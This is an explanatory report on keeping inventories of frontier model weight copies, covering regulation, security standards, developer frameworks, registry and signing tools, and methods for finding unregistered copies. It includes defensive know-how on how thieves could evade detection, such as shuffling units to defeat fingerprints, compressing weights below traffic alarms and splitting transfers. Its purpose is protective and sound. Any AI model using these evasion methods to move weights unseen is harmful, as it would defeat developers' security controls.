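California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing their approach to a list of subjects, including cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't mention any particular measure, such as a registry or a limit on copies. But developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promised an inventory in its framework would therefore be legally bound to keep one, which also gives developers a reason to promise little.

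SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovered that someone had stolen a forgotten checkpoint, the theft alone would not trigger that provision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to their models, but it did not require a list of copies. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

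Government guidance comes closer to calling for an inventory, though it isn't binding on private developers. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA issued with partners in November 2023, advise organisations to know where their AI assets reside and to have tools for tracking them. The advice covers models along with data, prompts and documentation, and doesn't specify what a record should contain.

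*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published by the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies in April 2024, is more useful for protecting weights in one place than for tracking copies. It recommends hardened interfaces and isolated storage, such as a separate enclave or a hardware security module. It is aimed at organisations that run models developed by someone else, so it is a poor guide to managing the many copies that training creates.

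The most precise instructions are in SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that the SL5 Task Force adapted for its standard. Two of its controls are relevant, though neither was written for AI. Under CM-8, which covers component inventory, an organisation lists the hardware, software and firmware that make up a system, without counting anything twice, and updates the list regularly. The list can include each component's owner and physical location. An AI developer that followed CM-8 would have a list of its servers, but the list wouldn't necessarily show which ones held weights.

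CM-12, on information location, fills that gap. The organisation chooses which kinds of information to track and documents where that information is, which system components store and process it, which users have access to those components, and any changes of location. An optional extension adds automated tools that search the systems for that information. If a developer chose to track model weights, CM-12 would give it most of the EU's registry. Because the control covers processing as well as storage, the developer would also have a record of the servers that run the model. CM-12 would not require it to record a purpose for each copy or to reduce the number of copies.

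ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has a control that calls for an inventory of information and other assets, including their owners. A company decides how finely to divide its assets, so it can be certified without listing every checkpoint. Its inventory might cover them all in a single line, such as "Model weights, owned by the research department."

These controls suggest that a weight inventory would be an ordinary security practice, although weights are an unusual asset. The technical difficulty is that software makes many copies quickly. A developer that already follows CM-8 and CM-12 would have the procedures, but it might update its records monthly, while an autoscaler may make new copies many times a day.

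### What developers say about themselves

The leading developers publish frameworks that describe how they will manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares several of them with the EU Code's commitments on safety and security. The frameworks mostly cover what developers plan to do, but developers sometimes claim in separate posts and reports that a measure is already in place. The table includes both kinds of statement, with the version and date, because developers revise them often.

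| Developer | Statement | Kind | What it covers | Signed the Code's security chapter by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announcement of its ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Claim of practice | People: two must authorise access to weights. Traffic: limits on outbound bandwidth | Yes |
| OpenAI | *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, June 2024 | Claim of practice | People: several must approve access to weight storage. Traffic: only to approved destinations | Yes |
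| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Commitment | Protection based on RAND's levels, rising with capability | Yes (Google) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Commitment | People: a core research team for high-risk models, a small number of experts for critical-risk ones | No |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Commitment | Traffic: physical bandwidth limits, as a likely measure for critical-risk models | Yes |
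| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Claim of practice | Places: isolated networks within Amazon's own cloud | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Claim of practice | Security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state attacker | Yes |

The signatures in the last column commit six of the seven companies to keeping a registry or a justified alternative. This commitment is more specific about where weights are than any of the measures in the fourth column, which mainly restrict people and traffic. Anthropic's bandwidth limits, like RAND's output limits, don't protect a copy outside the secure environments where they apply.

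Anthropic has given the fullest public account of its measures. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the table's first entry implements, defined a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic also published a report with separate sections on how it had met the deployment and security standards. An early version of the policy called for "strict inventory management" of the software components used in development and deployment, rather than of model weights. The company has replaced the policy since 2025, so these statements may not describe what it does today.

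In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main cloud provider. By November 2025, it also had agreements for computing capacity with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. These agreements don't show which sites hold frontier weights, since a customer can use rented machines for many purposes. But any site that trains or serves a model needs a copy of its weights, and keeping an inventory of those copies is harder with five or more infrastructure suppliers than with one.

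Meta's framework commits it to limiting people's access to a model only if Meta judges that the model has reached its high or critical risk threshold. Meta has also released the weights of many earlier models to the public, and tracking copies can't protect weights that are already public.

There is little independent confirmation of any of this. The Future of Life Institute compares what companies have written, which can reveal missing promises but can't show whether a company keeps the ones it makes. Outside auditors are involved in certification for standards such as ISO 27001, but the certificates cover security management in general. The EU Code calls for independent security reviews when a company's own expertise is inadequate, and for signatories to share available review reports with the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, except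 for redactions required by national security laws, but the public may see only a summary.

Developers have good reason not to publish a list of every place that stores frontier weights, because it would help thieves. An auditor could still confirm basic facts without revealing locations, such as how many copies the company had on record on a given date, how many it found in a search, and how many of those were missing from the record.

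## How does a weight inventory work, and what do registry and lineage tools supply?

The EU Code asks signatories for a registry of storage locations but lets them decide what each entry contains. Ordinary tools for managing AI models supply part of what a company would need, mainly version numbers, dates and links between files. These tools are designed to help engineers find and deploy the right version of a model, so they seldom show how many copies exist.

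### The record for one copy

Suppose a security team finds a terabyte of model files on a research server. An inventory entry with ten fields would be enough for the team to decide whether to delete them. The values below are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model identity | Root hash 7d02…, "Release 3, one byte per weight" |
| Copy identity | C6 |
| Location | Evaluation server 12, local disk |
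| Owner | A named researcher, with the evaluation team as backup |
| Purpose | Safety evaluation before release |
| Approver | Head of evaluation |
| Creation and expiry dates | 10 March, 24 March |
| Encryption key | Key number 118 |
| Parent copy | C2 |
| Status | Active |

An inventory entry needs separate fields for the model's identity and the copy's identity because there may be several identical copies of the same weights. The team needs the first to know what a thief would get and the second to know which copy it has found. A named owner helps only while that person works for the company, so the entry should also name a team that can take over. The approver should be someone other than the owner, since otherwise the approval adds no independent check.

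When a copy's expiry date arrives, its owner gets a reminder and has to justify keeping it. The key field holds a reference number, never the key itself, so the team can tell which copies would become unreadable if it destroyed that key. The team should also keep entries for deleted copies. If an old backup turns up two years later, the closed entry shows who reported deleting it.

A single entry for a whole serving fleet could read "the serving cluster in region 2, up to 2,500 servers", with a live count from the software that manages the servers.

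### From shard hashes to one manifest

The model identity should be a value that anyone with the files can recompute, such as a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. But a checkpoint consists of many files, and the inventory needs one value for the whole set.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It combines the hashes of all the files into a signed list called a manifest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide that recommends the same format, explains the procedure, which has four steps:

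1. Software computes a hash for each file: hᵢ = H(fileᵢ).
2. It writes a manifest that lists every file's path next to its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same text. It can then hash that text to get a single root hash for the model: r = H(path₁, h₁, …, pathₙ, hₙ).
4. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

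To verify a copy, software hashes the copy's files again and compares the results with the signed list. If even one bit of a shard has changed, its hash no longer matches and verification fails. Verification also fails if a file is missing, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates by deleting the configuration file of a small IBM model.

Red Hat also explains why simpler signing methods work poorly for large models. If a developer signed each file separately, someone could combine files from different versions and every signature would still pass. If the developer signed the whole model as one block, checking any part would require reading all of it.

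Hashing files separately also saves time. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, a 1 TB model takes about 17 minutes. If the model is split into 200 shards of 5 GB and each shard gets its own core, hashing takes five seconds, provided the storage can deliver data that fast. For extremely large files, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing portions of each file.

The root hash identifies a particular set of files, so it depends on how the weights are split into files as well as on the weights themselves. If an engineer saves the same weights in 400 shards instead of 200, the root hash changes. The inventory needs the parent field to connect the two sets.

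### Events that change the record

An entry is accurate only if it changes when the copy does. Six kinds of event matter.

| Event | What the inventory should record |
|---|---|
| Create | A new entry with a new root hash |
| Copy | A new entry with the same root hash and the source copy as parent |
| Convert | A new entry with a new root hash and the source copy as parent |
| Load | A higher count for the fleet or job, plus an entry for any new file on disk |
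| Move | A new entry for the destination, while the old one stays active until someone confirms the deletion |
| Retire | A change of status, then the date of deletion and the person who confirmed it |

In object storage, software usually moves a file by copying it and then deleting the original. If the deletion fails and the inventory has replaced the old address with the new one, the original becomes an unregistered copy.

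Transfers can also stop halfway, with only some of the shards copied. To catch this, the inventory can open an entry before the transfer starts and mark it complete only when the hashes at the destination match the manifest. An entry that is still incomplete a day later is worth investigating.

Weights are loaded too often for each load to have its own record, especially during reinforcement learning. One standing entry per training run that lists the machines involved would cover all the copies.

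### Voluntary entries and enforced ones

A person or a program has to report each event to the inventory. MLflow, a popular open-source tool for managing models, creates a registry entry only when a user's code requests one, either while saving the model or in a separate command. Amazon's SageMaker doesn't automatically register the models that users train there either, according to KodeKloud, an IT training company. Developers can add the command to their training scripts so that nobody has to remember to run it. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, describes a similar plan in which the ordinary command to save a model would also sign it. But these scripts don't run when a researcher copies a folder by hand, so they don't report the copy.

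A stricter design requires an inventory entry before a file can be written. A job that needs to save weights first requests an entry, giving an owner, a purpose and an expiry date. The inventory service checks the request and issues a short-lived permit for one destination. The storage system rejects large files without a permit. It hashes each file it receives and sends the hash to the inventory service, which completes the entry. A developer could build much of this with existing cloud storage permissions by letting only the inventory service grant write access.

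A storage system can't reliably detect whether a file contains weights, because a researcher could rename the file, encrypt it or split it into pieces below the size limit. The rule therefore has to restrict machines rather than files, so that any machine that can read weights can write only to storage that requires permits. A research server with an ordinary local disk defeats the scheme, because someone could copy weights to that disk without a permit.

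Enforcement also has drawbacks. If the inventory service failed, training jobs couldn't save checkpoints, and a crash during the outage would destroy all the work since the last save. Permits that last for a whole training run would reduce this risk. People can also still fill in a compulsory form badly. A busy researcher may well enter "test" as the purpose and choose the latest expiry date allowed.

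The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a related check, in which model hubs (services that store and distribute models) reject uploads with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. This would catch tampering but accept any number of properly signed copies.

A sensible compromise is to enforce inventory entries where finished checkpoints and release files are kept, since few people need to write there, and to rely on scripts and searches elsewhere. This works least well on research machines, where forgotten copies are most likely.

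### What model registries store

A model registry gives each version of a model a name, a number and descriptive data. MLflow, for example, lets users add tags, descriptions and aliases, which are movable labels such as "champion" for the version in production. It also links each version to the training run, saved model or notebook that produced it. Databricks' *Model Version*, the documentation for a commercial service that includes MLflow, lists one source address for each version's files.

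SageMaker has a similar structure, with versions organized into groups. AWS's *Model Registry Models, Model Versions, and Model Groups* explains that version numbers start at 1 and increase with each addition. AWS's *ModelPackage* lists all the fields, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* does the same for Vertex AI, Google's equivalent service. These lists can be compared with the ten fields of a weight inventory.

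| Inventory field | SageMaker | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Group and version number | Model name and version number |
| Copy identity | None for physical copies | None for physical copies |
| Location | Source address | Path to the model's files |
| Owner | Creator and last editor | Only if users add a label |
| Purpose | Description and tags | Description and labels |
| Approver | Approval status and a comment | Only if users add a label |
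| Dates | Created and last modified, no expiry | Created and last updated, no expiry |
| Encryption key | Optional customer key | Optional customer key |
| Parent copy | No dedicated field | Original model, if the entry is a copy |
| Status | Progress of the entry, and stage in the model's life | Current deployments |

One could easily mistake a registry for an inventory. In SageMaker, for example, an approved status applies to a model version, not to a particular copy on a particular machine.

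Neither list has a field for the model's physical copies. Vertex AI comes closest, because each entry lists the endpoints (network addresses that answer users' requests) where the model is running. But one endpoint can run on many servers, and the entry does not list them. In the illustrative fleet of 10,000 servers, one registered version could have about 30,000 copies.

Copying a model within Vertex AI creates a new entry in another region or project that links back to the original, but the original's entry doesn't list its copies. Google's command for listing models covers one location at a time, so a team looking for every copy would have to run it in every region of every project. According to Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry*, which uses Vertex AI's new name, a copy loses the original's aliases, evaluations, deployments and encryption settings.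 Whoever makes the copy chooses its encryption again, so it may be protected differently from the original.

Users can also export a model to a storage location of their choice. The registry entry has no field for past exports, and the registry does not track the weights after they are exported. Registration can also create copies. When a user supplies a container (a package of software for running the model), Google Cloud copies its contents, including any weights, to its own internal storage.

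Frontier developers may use internal tools with more fields than these. A company with an ordinary registry could still reuse the registry's names, version numbers and creation dates, and add a separate table of copies.

### Lineage as a graph

Lineage tools record how each file was produced from others. ML Metadata, an open-source library from Google, stores records of files, jobs that ran, and the links between them. OpenLineage, an open standard for data processing, defines messages that software sends when a job starts and finishes, which list the datasets the job read and wrote. Both produce a graph in which files and jobs alternate, because a job reads some files and writes others that later jobs read.

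A security team can follow this graph in either direction. If a quantized model leaks, the team can trace it back through the quantization job to the checkpoint and the people who handled it. The team can also find every version derived from a checkpoint that someone has tampered with. Vertex AI and MLflow link their registry entries to such records, so a team can start from a version number.

A lineage graph covers only jobs that report to it, which usually includes training pipelines but not copies that a person makes by typing a command. The graph may also still show a file that someone deleted last year, because the files derived from it must link back to a parent. Counting the files in the graph would therefore overstate the number of copies that exist.

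A lineage record can also be wrong, by accident or on purpose. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif points out that SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, document a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. Signatures can provide that verification.

### What a signature proves

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to its hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim describes something else about the model, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

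in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a general format for claims, each about a subject with a name and a hash. OpenSSF Model Signing uses that format for manifests. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines provenance claims about which system built a file and from what inputs. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, so signing is practical for large collections.

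These claims don't show where a copy is. A signature depends on the content of the files, so a thief's identical copy passes verification just as the original does. The Coalition for Secure AI says signing lets developers detect unauthorised distribution, but its example shows only that if a developer signs all its models, nobody else can convincingly publish an unsigned model as that developer's work. This deters impostors but not a thief who wants to run the weights privately, which doesn't require a signature.

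In-toto allows new types of claim, so a developer could sign claims about where copies are stored. Its storage service might sign a statement that it wrote copy C3 to a particular cloud on 6 March. Investigators could prove that the service had made the statement, but they couldn't tell from it whether C3 was there a month later, or whether anyone had made another copy.

Signatures also fail if an attacker controls the system that signs. Google (2025) says its guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being uncompromised. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also calls for a new signature after every quantization or fine-tuning.

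Claims can also get lost when a model moves. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion on the signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean follows a model from its developer through a public hub to a company's internal registry. The company's security team may keep all, some or none of the earlier claims. If the developer's signature covers a claim that the team drops, the team has to drop the signature too. An inventory that relied on files stored beside the weights could therefore lose its lineage, which is a good reason to keep the records in a separate system.

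### A worked example

In this invented example, a training run finishes on 3 March and saves a checkpoint of 1 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 TB. On 5 March, an engineer runs a quantization job that produces a 1 TB version for release. On 6 March, a release job sends this version to three cloud providers. On 10 March, a researcher copies the quantized version to the local disk of a research server to evaluate the exact model that users will get.

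| Copy | Root hash | Location | Owner | Created | Expires | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | a41f… | Research storage | Training team | 3 March | 3 March next year | None |
| C2 | 7d02… | Release storage | Release team | 5 March | When the model retires | C1 |
| C3 | 7d02… | Cloud A | Serving team | 6 March | When service there ends | C2 |
| C4 | 7d02… | Cloud B | Serving team | 6 March | When service there ends | C2 |
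| C5 | 7d02… | Cloud C | Serving team | 6 March | When service there ends | C2 |
| C6 | 7d02… | Evaluation server 12 | Researcher | 10 March | 24 March | C2 |

The lineage graph contains the same copies and the jobs that connect them:

```
training run
  └─ C1  checkpoint, 2 TB
       └─ quantization job
            └─ C2  quantized version, 1 TB
                 ├─ release job
                 │    ├─ C3  cloud A
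                 │    ├─ C4  cloud B
                 │    └─ C5  cloud C
                 └─ copy by hand
                      └─ C6  evaluation server 12
```

A version registry would probably have only two entries, one for the checkpoint and one for the quantized version. It would omit the three cloud copies, but those can be traced through the release job and the contracts with the providers. The researcher's copy on 10 March is the main gap. It has the same root hash as C2, so it isn't a new version and the registry doesn't change. A lineage tool would also miss it unless the researcher used software that reports to the tool, and the copy's signature would still verify.

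The inventory has an entry for C6 only if the researcher made one or the storage system required one. If there is an entry, the researcher gets a reminder on 24 March and either deletes the copy or asks for more time. Otherwise, the copy stays on a server that other people may later use for something else.

If the evaluation software saved a rearranged version of the weights to disk, as the loading system of Zhu and colleagues does, it would create a seventh copy whose root hash matches none of the manifests. The researcher could delete C6 on time, close the entry in good faith and still leave a terabyte of usable weights on the server. To prevent this, the inventory has to treat loading as an event that can create files.

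### Protecting the inventory itself

A complete inventory would help a thief pick the copy with the weakest protection. Without it, the thief could still search the network for copies, but searching takes time and may set off alarms.

Several MLflow flaws made public in 2026 show how this could happen. One, described in *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) in OSV, a public database of software flaws, let any logged-in user list every version of every registered model, regardless of permissions. The list included the addresses of the source files. Version 3.10.0 fixed the flaw.

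Other flaws exposed the files themselves. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker without an account could read files on the server through the function that registers model versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) covers a flaw that let users download saved models without permission. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (August 2026) describes how a logged-in user could register a version that pointed to someone else's files and then read them. Red Hat's *Bug 2441514 (CVE-2026-2635)* (2026) describes a default password that let people bypass MLflow's login.

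According to OSV's *CVE-2026-69146* (2026), any logged-in user could add dataset records to another user's training run, which would corrupt the lineage of the resulting model. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, describes a flaw that attackers could use to overwrite other users' model files.

None of these records describes a theft of frontier weights, and frontier developers may not rely on MLflow. MLflow's code is also public, so researchers can find flaws in it more easily than in a company's private tools. However, Action1, a security software company, claims in its bulletin *CVE-2026-69148* that attackers are exploiting another MLflow flaw, which requires no login to exploit.

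Several of these flaws were so serious because MLflow can both list models and provide their files. A weight inventory can hold addresses, hashes and names without permission to read the weights, so a thief who broke into it would still have to break into the storage. Most staff need to look up only one entry at a time, for example to find a file's owner, so the developer could reserve the full list for a few people and set an alarm for bulk searches.

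An administrator could also alter the inventory to hide a theft, for example by marking a copy as deleted but keeping it. An append-only log makes such changes visible. Each record is stored with a hash of its contents and the previous hash, hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so changing record 50 changes its hash and every later one. An administrator with full control could recompute the whole chain, so someone outside their control, such as an auditor, has to keep a recent hash for comparison.

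Sigstore already keeps a public log of this kind for signatures. The log is meant to stop a rogue insider from quietly signing new models in the company's name, but it only works if someone at the company checks it for unexpected entries. A public log of weight copies would reveal too much. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), also works with private logs. A developer could keep a private log for its inventory and give an auditor only the latest hash. Both kinds of log preserve false entries as well as true ones, and neither can show a copy that nobody entered.

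Splitting duties makes the inventory harder to falsify. One person requests a copy, another approves it, and a third confirms its deletion. The people who run the inventory shouldn't also administer the storage, because someone with both jobs could make a copy and remove the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly argues that, with signatures, attackers would have to compromise both the system that produces a model and the system that issues the signing keys to hide their involvement. Two administrators could still collude, and in a small security team the same few people may hold all the roles.

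## How can an unregistered copy be found?

If the researcher in the worked example never registered C6, the copy on the evaluation server, a security team has to search the company's systems for copies and compare what it finds with the inventory. For this comparison, called reconciliation, the list of observed copies is much harder to produce than the list of recorded ones.

### Comparing the record with the systems

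R is the set of recorded copies, and O is the set of observed copies. Suppose the evaluation software also left a rearranged file, C7, beside the unregistered C6. The inventory holds R = {C1, C2, C3, C4, C5}. The team searches clouds A and B and the company's own systems, but its contract doesn't let it search cloud C. The team observes O = {C1, C2, C3, C4, C6, C7}.

The copies observed but not recorded are O \ R = {C6, C7}. Usually somebody forgot or didn't bother to register them, but an intruder could also have assembled a copy and be about to send it out. Some will be false alarms, because a job that finished five minutes ago may not have reported to the inventory yet, so the team needs a short grace period.

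One copy, C5, was recorded but not observed (R \ O = {C5}), because the search never reached cloud C. In other cases, someone deleted or moved the copy without updating its entry, or a disk failed. Someone may also have stolen the disk, so the team should ask for evidence of deletion before it closes the entry.

Both lists have to identify each copy by its location as well as its hash. C6 has the same root hash as C2, so a team matching on hashes alone would conclude that C6 was already in the inventory. A copy on both lists can still need attention, for instance because its expiry date has passed. Reconciliation gives no direct sign of a copy that is on neither list.

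### Scanning storage

The simplest way to build the observed list is to scan disks and object storage for files that look like weights. Scanning by size takes the least work, because a program can read file sizes without opening the files. The scan might list every file above 1 GB and every folder above 100 GB. It will also pick up training data, video and backups of whole machines, and it will miss weights that someone has cut into small pieces and spread across many folders.

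The scanner can then read the start of each large file to check its format. A file in safetensors, a common format for weights, begins with a header that gives the name and shape of every block of numbers it contains. The scanner can use the header to work out how many weights the file holds without reading the rest, even if someone has renamed the file. Most false alarms will be open-weight models that researchers have downloaded. Any AI company has large numbers of these, though many are too small to be confused with a frontier model.

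Hashing settles most of the remaining cases. The scanner should compare the hashes of individual files rather than root hashes, because a root hash also covers file paths and changes if someone renames a shard. With SHA-256, false matches are unlikely enough to ignore. The scanner has to read every byte of a file to hash it, so it makes sense to hash only the files that pass the size and format checks. At 1 GB per second, one processor core would need more than 11 days to hash a petabyte (1,000 TB), and 100 cores would need almost three hours.

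Anyone who took control of a scanner that can read every copy could steal the weights. Such a scanner also conflicts with RAND's SL3, under which even authorised staff can't read the files directly. A safer design runs the scanner on each machine and lets only the hashes leave. One interface that Nevo and colleagues suggest for SL3 limits a server's output to 400 KB per hour. That is enough for 12,500 hashes of 32 bytes each, which would cover 62 copies of a model with 200 shards.

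### Why a hash match fails after a change

Changing a single bit gives a file an unrelated hash, so a hash can't show that two files are nearly the same.

Converting a model to another format can reorder the weights without changing their values, which is enough to stop the copy from matching the original file. Quantization, which rounds the weights, and pruning, which removes the less important ones, both directly alter a model's parameters, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). Encryption makes the file look like random data, and encrypting one file with two different keys gives two unrelated results.

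An inventory can list the hashes of official derived copies, such as the quantized release version C2, but it will not have hashes for unofficial ones, such as C7.

Encrypted copies are the hardest to find because encryption hides a file's format as well as its contents. Without the key, a scanner can read only the file's size, location and owner. That may be enough to justify an investigation if nobody has a reason to keep a 500 GB encrypted file on that server.

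### Fingerprints that survive changes

A weight fingerprint is a measurement that still identifies a model's weights after someone has altered or converted them. Researchers developed fingerprints mainly to show that one published model derives from another. A security team could use them to check files that look like weights but match no known hash.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) treat the question as a statistical test. They start by assuming that two models began training from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small components whose order is arbitrary. Ordinary training doesn't shuffle them, so unit 17 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of the original.

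The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, under the rule that no unit is used twice. If π(i) is the partner of unit i, and the layer has h units, the test computes

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

r equals 1 when every unit pairs with its own counterpart, and is close to 0 for unrelated models, whose units pair at random. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values from all layers.

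The Stanford team tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. For Llama 2, the p-values of related models were too small for the computer to represent, even for a model that had been trained on 750 billion more tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

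Exact p-values let the team choose a scan's false-alarm rate in advance. If the team compares 10,000 unrelated files with its model and raises an alarm only when p is below one in a billion, it should expect 0.00001 false alarms.

Anyone who knows the method can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore built a second test, which pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, using two sets of internal signals that a shuffle must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test also separated the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked when the team retrained single layers from scratch. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give guaranteed p-values, and it requires running the model.

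A newer method looks at how a model processes text. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, give a model 200 secret test inputs and record its internal state after each layer. The state is a long list of numbers, h⁽ˡ⁾ after layer l. For each layer, their method, TrFP, calculates three values:

- the size of the layer's change relative to the state it received, ρ⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖
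- the difference between this value and the previous layer's, ρ⁽ˡ⁾ − ρ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾
- the total distance from the starting state, ‖h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾‖

All three depend only on lengths, so shuffling the units doesn't change them. TrFP puts the values on a common scale and scores how similar two models are, with 1 as the maximum. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

The researchers tested TrFP on 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions. They compared it with five earlier methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. (PCS can't handle the quantized models, so it had 84 and 588.)

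| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling doesn't affect | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal states at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses to selected concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in the model's attention between paired inputs | 100% | 71.4% |
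| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

REEF flagged every unrelated pair as related at this threshold. Tang and colleagues trace such false alarms partly to a biased similarity measure, which gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. Correcting the bias didn't solve the problem, because separately trained models develop similar internal states. After the correction, one Qwen3 model still scored higher with an unrelated model (0.685) than with its own fine-tuned version (0.674), so a stricter threshold wouldn't have eliminated all of REEF's errors.

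A perfect score on 672 unrelated pairs is good evidence, but even if the pairs were independent, it would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.45%. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 unrelated model files would produce about 45 false alarms. The pairs share models, so the real uncertainty is larger. The biggest models in this test had about 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

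TrFP scores stayed high even after heavy changes to a model. The score was above 0.99 for a model that had received 700 billion tokens of further training, and about 0.88 for one pruned from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion. The researchers also trained models to escape detection. Training against known test inputs pushed the score on those inputs towards −1, but the score on the owner's secret inputs stayed above 0.5, and stronger attacks mostly damaged the model. The method therefore depends on keeping the inputs secret, and a company could reveal them by running them on an intruder's machine.

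A TrFP fingerprint takes less than 0.3 MiB, so it could leave a server within the 400 KB hourly limit. Producing one is harder, because the team has to load the suspicious file and run it. Running a 1 TB model occupies a whole server, and a file in an unfamiliar layout may not load at all.

For routine scans, measuring the files directly would be easier. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) does this with standard linear algebra, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also works from the weights. Spectral methods summarise a table of weights by quantities such as its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Shuffling the table's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. The scanner must still be able to parse the file's layout, and no fingerprint of this kind can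 identify weights inside an encrypted file.

Other fingerprints use only a model's answers, which helps when a thief offers the stolen model as an online service, but they are easier to evade. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten such schemes and avoided identification on 65% to 100% of the test questions.

### Comparing logs with approved copies

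Scanning finds copies that exist at the time of the scan, while logs can reveal copying even if the copy has since been deleted. Object storage can record which account read each file and when. If an account reads all 200 shards of a model, it has probably made a copy, and the team can check the inventory for a matching approval. The researcher's copy would show up this way if the release storage kept such a log.

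Ordinary loading is the main source of false alarms. If each of 10,000 servers restarts once a day and reads the complete model, and 0.1% of these loads lack a matching record because of delays or errors, the team gets ten false alarms a day. It can reduce them by approving a whole fleet in advance, but then an intruder who controls one of those servers can read the weights without triggering an alarm.

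Storage logs also miss copies that don't come from the storage service, such as when one server sends weights straight to another or a colleague copies C6 from the evaluation server. Network logs help because they record how much data passed between two machines. Nevo and colleagues' SL3 includes automated detection of unusual traffic, with warning signs such as large increases in volume and long connections. But terabyte transfers are routine inside a training cluster, so volume is a weaker warning sign there.

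Compression makes it hard to choose a threshold for an alarm based on volume. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per weight. After some repair training, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals rather than on tests of a repaired model.

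If the result for the small model carried over to one with 1 trillion weights, a 2 TB checkpoint would shrink to about 144 GB. An alarm set at 500 GB would miss it, both in storage scans and on the network. When setting output limits, Nevo and colleagues recommend assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size. A tenth of 2 TB is 200 GB, and an alarm set there would still miss the compressed file if it were sent in a single transfer. A lower threshold catches more but adds false alarms, and a thief can still split the transfer into smaller parts. The team should therefore add up the traffic from each account over weeks.

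### Tracing data flows

Data-flow tracing follows information from the programs that read it to the files they write. An operating system handles most reads and writes, so it can label any program that opens the weights, and then everything that program saves. Tracing would connect C6 to C2 through the copy command, and C7 to C6 through the evaluation software. The method works even if a program quantizes or encrypts the weights, because the label doesn't depend on the contents of the new file.

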